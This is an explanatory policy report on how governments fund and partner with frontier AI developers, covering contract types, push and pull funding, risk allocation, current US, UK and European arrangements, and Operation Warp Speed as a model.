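# Public-private partnerships for frontier AI development: funding, accountability and secrecy

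## What a public-private partnership is and how governments pay private developers

A public-private partnership is a lasting arrangement in which a government and private firms share the cost, risk and control of a project. The older American examples are mostly canals, roads and bridges. *Operation Warp Speed and the COVID-19 Vaccine* (Thiagaraj and Schulman, 2021) gives an example from 1785, when George Washington, then a private citizen, started a company to open the Potomac River to shipping. More recent partners have built rockets for NASA and developed COVID-19 vaccines.

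Governments are deciding whether to enter partnerships with frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A government can deal with these companies as a customer, funder, part-owner or director. The recurring questions in debates over which role to choose are who bears the loss if the work fails, who owns the results, how much the public may know about the work, and who checks the government as well as the company.

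There is no internationally accepted definition of a public-private partnership. The World Bank's *PPP Reference Guide* (2021) defines it strictly, as a long-term contract to provide a public asset or service in which the private party carries significant risk and management responsibility and is paid according to its performance. A 2008 OECD text, quoted in the training guide PPP Certification, extends the term to informal and strategic partnerships. That broader definition would include a memorandum in which an AI company and a ministry promise to cooperate. The World Bank's would not, because neither side has put anything at risk.

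In a public-private partnership, the government and a company share cost, risk and control, which distinguishes it from ordinary purchasing, regulation and nationalisation. A ministry that buys a year of chatbot subscriptions has no say in how the company builds its next model and loses nothing if that model disappoints. A regulator has a say but provides none of the money. A government that nationalises a company takes on all of the cost, risk and control.

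The boundaries are less firm than that suggests. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, remark in a footnote that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, and vice versa. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, compares a government's choice between contract and nationalisation to a carmaker's choice between signing an agreement with a parts supplier and buying the supplier. He argues that ownership matters because the owner decides everything the contract does not cover, a power economists call residual control rights.

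### The instruments

Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency must use a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for the government's own use, and it uses a grant or cooperative agreement when it mainly wants to support an activity that serves the public.

Under a grant, the agency typically pays at the start or as the work proceeds, and does not expect to be substantially involved. The recipient must make an honest attempt, but if the attempt fails, the public loses its money and the recipient loses whatever it contributed. A cooperative agreement divides the loss in the same way, but the agency expects to be substantially involved, for instance by having its own scientists design some of the tests.

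Procurement contracts differ mainly in how they set the price. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs as they arise, up to a ceiling and often with a fee on top, even if the work fails. Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a price at the outset, and the contractor pays for any overrun. An earlier wording of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US federal purchasing, gave the contractor full responsibility for costs under a firm-fixed-price contract and minimal responsibility under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. Incentive contracts lie in between, with a target cost and a formula that raises the contractor's profit if costs come in below the target and lowers it if they come in above. Contracts that pay a fee as a percentage of cost are illegal because the contractor would earn more by spending more.

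Fixed price is the default in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's current text on pricing, *Types of Contracts*. Under an executive order of April 2026, agency heads must also approve a written justification for large contracts on other terms, starting at $100 million at the Pentagon and $10 million at most civilian agencies. Research and development contracts are exempt, so agencies can still use cost reimbursement for work such as developing a new AI model. A fixed price does not guarantee a result, because the regulation allows fixed-price contracts for a set level of effort, often for a research study. These pay the contractor for working the agreed hours, whatever the work produces.

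An other transaction is a federal agreement that is not a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement and is exempt from many of their rules. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes the starting point as a "blank sheet of paper." Officials and the company negotiate the terms, including who owns the resulting inventions, so who pays, when, and who bears any losses depend on the agreement. Many companies that do not normally sell to the military like this freedom because the standard terms would require them to set up a special accounting system. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2016, and by 2024 the yearly total had passed $18 billion.

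Congress requires the Pentagon to meet one of four conditions for a prototype. Under the U.S. Code (2017), one condition is that at least a third of the total cost comes from outside the federal government. A technology company can usually avoid sharing the cost because another condition is the significant participation of one "nontraditional" defence contractor, and GAO's figures list Microsoft as nontraditional. If the prototype began with a competition and succeeds, the Pentagon may give the same company the production work without another competition.

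The flexibility of other transactions weakens oversight, especially of the contractor's costs. Ten of the 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined planned to return to standard contracts for production, and officials said one reason was to see costs more clearly. Executive orders nonetheless call for wider use of other transactions. The statutes still tie them to research and prototyping, but MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) describes an option for Congress to loosen that restriction.

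With an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a set quantity of a product before the product exists, and pays on delivery. The firm funds the work itself and loses that money if the work fails. The government risks having to buy something it no longer needs, because the emergency has passed or a rival firm has made something better.

With a government loan, the firm receives money before it does the work and must repay it with interest whether or not the work succeeds. With a loan guarantee, a bank lends the money, and the government pays nothing upfront but promises to repay the bank if the firm cannot. In both cases the firm bears losses first, and taxpayers lose money only if it cannot pay its debts. This protects taxpayers when the borrower is a large company with other income, but a government loan to a start-up whose only product is the project is close to a grant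 that the firm repays only if it succeeds.

A government that takes an equity stake buys part of the company, with or without voting rights, and pays at the time of purchase. The stake may become worthless if the company fails, but if the company prospers, the government shares in the gains, which it would not do under an ordinary grant or purchase. Governments can also finance risky firms without taking shares. BARDA, the US agency that funds medical defences against pandemics and bioterrorism, offers financing and services much as a venture capital firm does but takes no equity, according to Thiagaraj and Schulman.

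Lastly, a government can give support in kind, such as computing time, land, data or staff time. US law allows this, since the "thing of value" that an agency transfers under a grant can be property or services as well as money. If the project fails, the government loses the computing time but keeps the computer. Companies can also give the government support in kind, for example by giving officials access to their models. Contributions in kind are easy to overlook in a budget because often nobody puts a price on them.

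### Push and pull funding

Economists divide these payments into push and pull funding. Push funding, such as grants, cost reimbursement and free computing time, goes towards the cost of the work whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding, such as prizes and advance purchase commitments, is promised for a result and paid only on delivery. Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué's *Case for More Pull Financing* describes push funding as a bet on particular innovators and pull funding as a reward for any solution that meets criteria set beforehand.

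A grant and a reward for success can be worth the same to a firm. In an invented example, a project costs $1 billion, has a 1 in 5 chance of success, and would earn the firm $4 billion if it succeeded. Its expected revenue is $800 million, so the firm expects to lose $200 million and does not invest. A $250 million grant would give the firm an expected profit of $50 million. Promising an extra $1.25 billion if the project succeeds would do the same, because a 1 in 5 chance of $1.25 billion is worth $250 million on average.

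Ridley, Sun and Xu propose another method, in which the funder refunds part of the firm's costs only if the project fails. In the example, a $312.5 million refund would have the same effect.

| | Grant of $250 million | Extra reward of $1.25 billion | Refund of $312.5 million on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, if the project fails | loses $750 million | loses $1 billion | loses $687.5 million |
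| Firm, if it succeeds | gains $3.25 billion | gains $4.25 billion | gains $3 billion |
| Firm, on average | gains $50 million | gains $50 million | gains $50 million |
| Government, if the project fails | pays $250 million | pays nothing | pays $312.5 million |
| Government, if it succeeds | pays $250 million | pays $1.25 billion | pays nothing |
| Government, on average | pays $250 million | pays $250 million | pays $250 million |

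The averages match, but the firm behaves differently in each column. If extra effort could raise the chance of success by one percentage point, that effort would be worth $40 million to the firm with the grant, $52.5 million with the larger reward and about $37 million with the refund, so pull funding gives the strongest reason to try hard. It also protects the government against a firm that knows its idea is poor. Such a firm might accept a grant, pay its staff for two years and give up, but it has nothing to gain from a reward it does not expect to earn. However, pull funding leaves the firm to raise the whole $1 billion, which a small company may be unable to do. Ridley and colleagues find that the refund works best in markets big enough to reward success but too small to justify the initial investment. All three payments assume that the firm would otherwise expect to lose money. If success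 would earn $6 billion, the firm would expect to gain $200 million unaided and would not need any of them.

A pull promise also motivates a firm only as far as the firm trusts it. Once the firm has spent its money and developed a product, the buyer can push the price down because the firm cannot recover its investment. Economists call this hold-up, and a firm that foresees it will not invest. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) explains how an advance market commitment, a binding pledge to help pay for future purchases, can solve this problem, and finds that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is.

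Donors pledged $1.5 billion towards purchases of pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries. Ten years on, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, reported three vaccines, more than 150 million immunised children and an estimated 700,000 lives saved. It is harder to say how much of that would have happened without the pledge. Funders can also pay for development and promise to buy the product. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, did both, as Robertson and Wu (2023) describe in *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*.

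### Who should carry which risk

The standard rule for dividing risk in a partnership is that the party best able to manage each risk should bear it. The Commonwealth Secretariat states this rule in nearly those words and treats the transfer of risk to the private side as the key element of the contract. The World Bank is more careful, describing risk transfer in its guide as only a means of giving the firm full responsibility for management and a reason to serve the public interest.

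Building a bridge shows how risks can be assigned to the party that can control them. Under traditional contracting, the government hires firms for separate stages of the work and bears the risk of the whole project. Thiagaraj and Schulman cite Boston's "Big Dig" road project, whose cost rose from $7.7 billion to $13.6 billion in under a decade. In a partnership, the builder might cover cost overruns and earn its revenue from future tolls. It is reasonable for the builder to cover overruns because it controls the construction. Tolls are a worse fit, since traffic depends on the economy and on what other roads the government opens. Risks could be split similarly for AI. A developer can reduce the risk that its engineers botch a training run, but can do very little about the risk that a new government cancels the programme.

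Some risks are beyond anyone's control, so the party "best able to manage" them has to be the one best able to absorb the loss. This counts against a common argument for partnerships, that private finance is cheaper. Hart finds the argument strange because it is hard to imagine anyone better placed to borrow or provide insurance than a government with the power to tax.

### What a contract cannot specify

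The risk rule assumes that the parties can write down who answers for what. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny ask what happens when they cannot. In their model a manager runs a public service, say a prison, and can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The benefit to society is

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

and the cost of running the service is

C = C₀ − c(e).

Here c(e) is the money saved by cutting costs, b(e) is the quality lost as a result, and β(i) is the gain from improvements, net of their cost. The contract covers a basic service at a set price. Its wording allows both kinds of change, and the parties cannot specify them in it because no outsider, such as a court, could verify them.

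Cutting costs is socially optimal only up to the point where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, which means that one more dollar's worth of effort saves exactly a dollar after subtracting the damage to quality. A private owner can cut costs without permission and keeps the savings, so it ignores the damage to quality and cuts too far, stopping only when c′(e) = 1. To profit from a quality improvement, the owner must bargain with the government. If the two split the gain evenly, the owner puts less effort into quality than is socially optimal, but more than a public employee would. The employee needs approval for both kinds of change, and the government can replace him, so he gets little of any gain and makes little effort. Private provision is therefore cheaper than public provision in the model, but its quality may be better or worse.

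The model is even slightly biased towards private ownership, because it assumes that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. The three economists give the use of untrained prison guards as an example of a cost cut that this assumption excludes.

Their evidence is limited, as they acknowledge. Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over fifteen months and recorded 214 injuries to prisoners and staff in the private prison, against 21 and 51 in the public ones. The state played down the gap because the prisons may have reported incidents differently. At a private detention centre in New Jersey, the contract specified the types of worker the company should hire but still allowed it to hire former warehouse guards. During a riot there in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

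The same reasoning favors private firms for making weapons but not for running armies. A government can specify how a missile must perform, and invention matters a great deal in weapons. But a company that owned a country's nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency until the government paid more. The government can dismiss a general on suspicion, but it could do nothing about the company until the company had clearly broken its contract.

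Invention matters a great deal in frontier AI, which favours private ownership. But although an official can easily write a required test score into a contract, it is much harder to specify how thoroughly a company should search for dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet thought to test for. The company can cut back that search without breaching the contract.

Hart's later paper applies the idea to partnerships, which he defines as contracts to both build and run a facility. A company that will run a prison after building it has a reason to spend money on making it easy to run, which a company that only builds it lacks. But it may also be tempted to save on running costs at the expense of quality, for example by installing an electric fence to replace guards. A partnership therefore works best where the government can specify the service well but the building poorly. Hart suggests that hospitals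 may fit this description and that prisons and schools probably do not, and he calls the model "extremely preliminary". If the trained model is treated as the building, a contract to train an AI system and then run it for the government makes sense only where officials can say in advance what good service is.

*Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* also assumes incomplete contracts, but concludes that the party that values the benefits more should own the asset, even if the other party makes the key investment. On that view, the government should own an AI system if it values the system's public benefits more than the company does, even if the company supplied all the ideas behind it.

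## What governments and frontier AI companies give each other today

Governments pay frontier AI developers less than the headline figures, and some of the largest recent contributions have gone the other way. Press releases tend to mix ceilings, the most an agency may pay under an agreement, with obligations, the amounts it has legally committed so far. Headline totals may also include private investment that officials hope to attract, or computing credits, which let researchers use a company's machines or models without paying.

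### The Pentagon's prototype agreements

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes. A month later it awarded agreements with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Anthropic described its award as a two-year "other transaction" agreement for prototypes.

The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the Pentagon would have to exercise every option to spend that much, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. When it signed with OpenAI, it obligated just under $2 million, about 1% of OpenAI's ceiling, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* still gave the figure as $2 million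 in spring 2026, and reported that OpenAI had received more from a little-noticed $3.5 million contract for AI training at US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Poulson may have been repeating the original figure, because "other transactions", the type of agreement used for these awards, do not appear on USAspending, the public database of federal spending. That also makes it hard to find how much the Pentagon has obligated to Anthropic, Google or xAI.

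Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts make up less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If the 1% applies to that year, all government agencies together paid Anthropic less than $46 million. That figure may leave out sales through intermediaries such as Palantir, a defence software company that has built Anthropic's Claude models into its work on classified networks.

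The companies get data as well as money from these agreements. Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract papers through a lawsuit and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including logistics, military intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". All four agreements have an information-sharing clause under which data flow in both directions. Anthropic said it would fine-tune its prototypes (train an existing model further) on Defense Department data that no ordinary customer could supply. It also said the two sides would exchange performance data and feedback from operations.

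In return, the Pentagon gets some say over how its versions of the models behave. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI signed an update that allows the military to use its services on classified networks, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). An earlier version released by the Pentagon called for special models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a request. OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed the released version as final and then withdrew the confirmation, so the matter is not fully settled. Either way, the Pentagon was negotiating over the product's design, which goes beyond ordinary purchasing.

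On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. US Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in July that the Pentagon had released almost nothing about the terms except that they permit any lawful operational use. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. Anthropic was missing from the list after a dispute over limits on military use. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September officials were moving classified work off Anthropic's models.

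Federal agencies often commit only a small part of an AI contract's potential value. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 federal contracts, dated from September 2023 to March 2026, whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion of a potential $91.8 billion, or about 8%. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of the potential value. These totals cover all contractors, so they are weak evidence about frontier developers in particular.

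### The Genesis Mission

In the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to build a national AI platform for science, most of the support goes from companies to the government. The programme now involves more than a dozen federal agencies. On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to its consortium. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD pledged $1 billion and $500 million respectively, and OpenAI pledged $200 million, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The other eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million.

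OpenAI has promised this one programme an amount equal to the most the Pentagon could pay the company under the 2025 prototype agreement, and about a hundred times what the Pentagon committed at signing.

The Department of Energy has also offered research teams $293 million in cash and required the large teams to include a private partner. More companies took part in the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profits. Some of this money probably reaches companies, but the share that goes to frontier developers is unclear.

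A pledge of $200 million in credits costs the company less than $200 million. The company has to pay to run the machines, but it gives up the full price only if it could have sold the same computing time to someone else. For example, if each dollar of credit costs 50 cents to provide and researchers use only 80% of the credits, the pledge costs $80 million. These figures are invented, since companies do not usually publish the real ones. The company may also gain later, because scientists who build their software and habits around its models may keep paying for them after the credits run out.

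Donated computing credits can be worth their full price to scientists who would otherwise have bought the same service. They are worth less to scientists who would have preferred a different model, or who needed money to hire people, since credits can't pay salaries.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026, with up to £300 million in support, of which £100 million is public money, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI for biology, are also partners, but the Cabinet Office did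 not give a value for their contributions. The announcement has no timetable for spending the money or credits.

The lab will start with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent non-profit, and the government wants philanthropists to help fund it. A government grant to a non-profit like this is ordinary push funding. The government, OpenAI and Anthropic all contribute to the lab. Under the announced terms, neither company receives any of the £100 million, though the lab could later spend some of it on their services.

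Access may matter more here than the credits. Developers often block their models from answering detailed biology questions because the answers might help someone make a weapon. "Trusted access" usually means that vetted users can get past some of these blocks. A biosecurity laboratory needs to do the kind of work that the public versions refuse, and it could not buy that permission on the open market. The lab may come to depend on this access, but the companies can withdraw it, and the government would have no ready substitute.

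### Europe's attempts to create developers

The American and British arrangements bring in companies that already lead the field, while European governments are trying to create such companies, or laboratories that could take their place. Mistral, a French firm, is the best-known European developer, but SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, says that Europe has "almost no home-grown frontier labs". *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) describes the agency's response.

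SPRIND is running a €125 million contest to find three new frontier developers. It planned to support ten teams for 24 months from July 2026 with computing, technical staff and help in building a company. An equal split would give each team no more than €12.5 million. In autumn 2028 SPRIND will choose up to three winners, and it hopes each will then raise €1 billion from private investors. The contest is push funding, since SPRIND pays for the attempts and leaves the large reward to investors, so a team could meet every technical goal and still fail to raise the €1 billion.

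The Commission also held a contest to build a single open model. In June 2026 it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build the model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The rules called for more than 400 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The consortium will make the model openly available, so the public won't have to buy access to it. The Commission announced no sum of money or amount of computing time with the award, so it is impossible to tell how much of the cost of training such a large model the support will cover.

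The largest sums are for planned AI gigafactories, very large data centres where companies, universities and public bodies can train and run models. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them. The EU and its member states would pay up to €10 billion, and the Commission expects at least €20 billion from private investors (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*).

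ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that up to four smaller sites can each receive €100 million from the EU at first and another €400 million when they expand. Up to three larger sites can each receive €200 million and then €800 million. Participating member states match the EU's money. If all seven sites went ahead and expanded, the EU would pay €5 billion and the states another €5 billion, which accounts for the whole €10 billion.

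The opening phase would cost the EU €1 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that only about that much was committed, which suggests that the EU has yet to commit the other €4 billion. Paying in stages limits the public's losses, since officials can stop before the expansion if a site attracts few users. It also gives investors a weaker promise, since they have to plan a site without knowing whether the second payment will come.

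No gigafactory had won funding by December 2026. Bidding closed on 12 November, and the Commission expects to choose the winners early in 2027. The winners will be consortia of companies, investors and public bodies, and AI developers will benefit mainly by using the computing power. Much of the money may go to American chipmakers, as the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm for access to hardware.

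The newest arrangement is the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), published by the Élysée, the French president's office, the initiative plans to pool public computing capacity and private investment in a new research laboratory. The Élysée put the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, the Lebanese news site Libnanews reported. Private partners account for €800 million of this over five years. The founders include AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. They are contributing money, computing time and engineers' help, and the organisers have not disclosed how much of the contribution is cash.

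The seven governments are studying whether to add 100 million hours a year of computing on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, for five years. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, the hours would be worth €200 million a year, or €1 billion over five years. This is about as much as the announced total, so the total probably leaves out most of the public computing or values it at a much lower price. The hours would also be worth less if they were spread across many small machines, because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

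The governments plan to set up a public consortium that will own the laboratory. The laboratory, a non-profit company, will hire researchers, choose projects and divide up the computing time. It intends to study models of the physical world, new methods of learning and tools for science, and it may spin off companies. The founders want open science but have not yet set the licences under which outsiders could use the results. They expect to start operations in the second quarter of 2027.

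The same Paris summit produced private investment that governments encouraged but did not fund. Eighty companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The Commission is also working on a fund that would buy stakes in technology companies.

### Public money beside private money

| Arrangement | Instrument | Public money | Support in kind | Direction |
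|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon prototypes | Other transactions | Ceiling of $800 million; just under $2 million obligated to OpenAI at signing | Military data and feedback | Government to companies, with data going both ways |
| Genesis Mission | Company pledges, plus federal awards to research teams | $293 million offered to teams | $2.4 billion in tools and credits | Mostly companies to public research |
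| AI Biosecurity Lab | Public funding of a non-profit | £100 million | Up to £200 million in credits, access and support | Government and companies to the lab |
| SPRIND contest | Staged push funding | €125 million | Computing and advice, within that sum | Government to new companies |
| EUROPA | Contest | No sum announced | No amount announced | Commission to a consortium |
| AI gigafactories | Tender with joint funding | Up to €10 billion, about €1 billion committed | Possible hardware access from chipmakers | Governments to consortia |
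| European Future AI Initiative | Non-profit owned by a public consortium | No separate cash sum announced | 100 million chip hours a year under study; part of the private €800 million | Governments and companies to the lab |

*EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*, published by The Decoder, reports that major US technology companies plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres in 2026 alone, roughly 20 times the European package. The gap between European public funding and US company spending is wider still, because the €30 billion will be spent over several years and private investors are meant to supply at least two-thirds of it. The public share, €10 billion or about $11.5 billion, is less than 2% of what the US companies plan to spend in 2026.

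Individual companies now hold more money than most of these programmes could offer. In mid-2026 Anthropic held roughly $132 billion in cash and other liquid assets, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. It earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months, a rate that would match the full $200 million ceiling of a Pentagon agreement in about five weeks. It has also signed contracts for computing and infrastructure that could total $807 billion. It can cancel some, including a lease of computing power from SpaceX, but must pay for others whether or not it uses the machines.

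A developer's most important partners are other companies. Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, supply much of its computing and sell its models through their cloud services. According to Reuters, 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 came through the two companies, which kept about 16 cents of every dollar. Both own part of Anthropic and also compete with it. A government that offers such a company money to gain influence over it is competing with these investors.

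These figures come from one of the richest developers, and public money can matter more to smaller ones. A start-up in the SPRIND contest could hardly begin without computing that somebody else pays for. Funding of €12.5 million can support a lot of work by ten people with an untested idea, but it would make almost no difference to Anthropic's plans.

### What governments supply besides money

Governments have other things to offer, some of them harder to replace. The simplest is buying the companies' products. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million of its staff used AI tools over five months, and each large agency that adopts a product makes it easier to sell to the next. OpenAI and xAI both used their Pentagon awards to announce new government businesses. The revenue is small so far, but a military that has built its routines around a model is likely to remain a customer for years.

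Governments also control data that companies cannot obtain elsewhere, such as records of military operations or national laboratory experiments. Fine-tuning on such data can make a model better at work that no public text describes. The agency that provides the data learns what the model can do.

Security clearance works similarly. A company can run its model on a classified network only if the government approves the system, and that approval gives it a market that its foreign rivals cannot enter. Governments could also help companies protect their model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with a copy run the model, from foreign spies, but none of the arrangements described here has that as its announced purpose.

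Land and electricity are becoming more important as data centres grow. Anthropic's long-term computing commitments covered 3.5 gigawatts early in 2026, roughly the output of three or four large nuclear reactors. A company cannot buy that much power quickly if the grid cannot deliver it or a local authority refuses a permit. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan includes support for data centres and stronger power grids, but Denford and colleagues could not determine how much the federal government spends on data centres. Such a total would also leave out faster permits and the use of public land, which might be worth more to a developer than a grant.

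The government's approval also affects a company's other business. Anthropic warned investors that official attitudes towards it could influence its commercial customers and partners, even though government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue. Officials can also intervene directly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to every other country. To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, including those in the United States, until the department lifted the restrictions.

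## The case for building AI the way COVID-19 vaccines were built

Operation Warp Speed combined most of the instruments described so far. In 2020 the US government paid for companies' research, promised to buy vaccines that did not yet exist, used other transaction agreements to avoid slower purchasing rules, and helped manufacturers find staff and supplies. Some people want the government to do the same for AI, so that officials set the goal and pay for speed while private companies do most of the work.

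The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Defense Department. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* states the goal as producing and delivering 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021. A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more to develop.

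### How the programme worked

Most vaccine candidates fail, so officials backed six at once, two from each of three technologies. Moderna and the partnership of Pfizer and Germany's BioNTech used messenger RNA, which makes the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus. The Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines carried coronavirus genes into the body inside a different, disabled virus. Novavax and the partnership of Sanofi and GSK used proteins. Regulators had never licensed a messenger RNA vaccine, and some experts thought the technology had almost no chance of working.

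D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, give the economic case for including it anyway. Vaccines of the same type tend to fail together, because the whole type may not work against a given disease. They take their odds from a model of 20 candidates that companies were developing at the time. The four with the best individual odds each had a 28.8% chance. If their failures were unrelated, the chance of at least one success would be

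1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴ = 74.3%.

But three of the four used an inactivated virus, so the actual figure in the model is 63.1%. Replacing one of those three with a messenger RNA vaccine raises it to 65.8%, even though that vaccine had only a 21.6% chance alone. The gain is small, but it matters because a vaccine could prevent trillions of dollars of pandemic damage. All 20 candidates together would have had an 87.3% chance. Christopher Snyder, who co-wrote the paper, had joined colleagues in May 2020 in calling for $70 billion to be spent on 15 to 20 vaccines.

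The companies also started large-scale manufacturing while their trials were still running. A drug company normally waits for approval, since a production line for a failed vaccine is worth little. The government took on much of that risk so that doses would be ready when regulators authorized them.

Vaccine trials normally run in three phases. The first tests safety in a small group, usually fewer than 100 people. The second looks for early signs that the vaccine works, and the third tests it on thousands. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, let companies combine or overlap these phases and run some animal studies alongside the human ones. Officials prepared sites for the largest trials while companies were still applying to start the smallest. *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports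 that the FDA also cut its review between the second and third phases from as much as six months to about three weeks. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that every company still collected safety and antibody data from a small group before testing on thousands.

Before any of the vaccines had approval, the government signed contracts to buy hundreds of millions of doses, so the companies knew how much they could sell and at what price.

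Two people ran the programme. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GSK, led the science, and General Gustave Perna led the logistics. Their board could make decisions without asking the White House. Each vaccine had its own coordination team, and every agency except the FDA had to inform the team's leader before contacting the manufacturer. Officers stationed in the factories reported problems as they arose.

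The Defense Department gave a lot of practical help. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and 16 military staff filled in as quality controllers at two sites. By December 2020 officials had used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue, on 18 supply contracts. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians. Alex Azar, the health secretary at the time, told the policy newsletter Statecraft that the programme would not have happened without the Pentagon. He credited the help partly to his friendship with the defence secretary and warned against designing future programmes that depend on such luck.

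### Moderna and Pfizer

Moderna was a small company that had never brought a product to market, and it could not have paid for large trials and new factories on its own. Robertson and Wu describe how the government increased its funding in steps. It offered up to $483 million for the early trials, added $472 million for the later ones, and then committed up to $1.5 billion for making and delivering 100 million doses. The HHS contract for those doses had a firm fixed price.

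Pfizer, a much larger company, turned down development money and signed only a purchase commitment. Its first award, in July 2020, was an "other transaction" agreement to scale up manufacturing, according to a later Department of Defense (2020) contract. The table lists the contracts as of March 2021, from the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). The price per dose is the purchase value divided by the number of doses.

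| Company | Purchase | Doses | Price per dose | Separate development money | Status in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | $5.97 billion | 300 million | $19.90 | none | Authorised |
| Moderna | $4.94 billion | 300 million | $16.47 | $954 million | Authorised |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1 billion | 100 million | $10.00 | $456 million | Authorised |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | 300 million | $4.00 | none | Late trials |
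| Novavax | $1.6 billion | 100 million | $16.00 | none | Late trials |
| Sanofi/GSK | $2.04 billion | 100 million | $20.40 | $30.8 million | Early trials |

Including development money, Moderna's doses cost the government about $19.65 each, almost the same as Pfizer's, though their purchase price was lower. The products were also similar, and the main difference was when the government paid and how much it stood to lose. If Moderna's vaccine had failed in its last trial, the government would have lost most of the $954 million it spent on development, whereas Pfizer would have lost its own development money if its vaccine had failed.

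For the other companies, it is harder to separate push funding from pull funding. The Congressional Research Service lists AstraZeneca and Novavax as selling doses only, but D'Souza and colleagues write that every company except Pfizer received some money for research and early manufacturing. D'Souza and colleagues also describe payment as conditional on authorisation for all the companies, whereas the Institute for Progress says the government had agreed to buy from the companies other than Pfizer even if their vaccines were never authorised. If the Institute for Progress is right, some of what the table counts as purchases was push funding.

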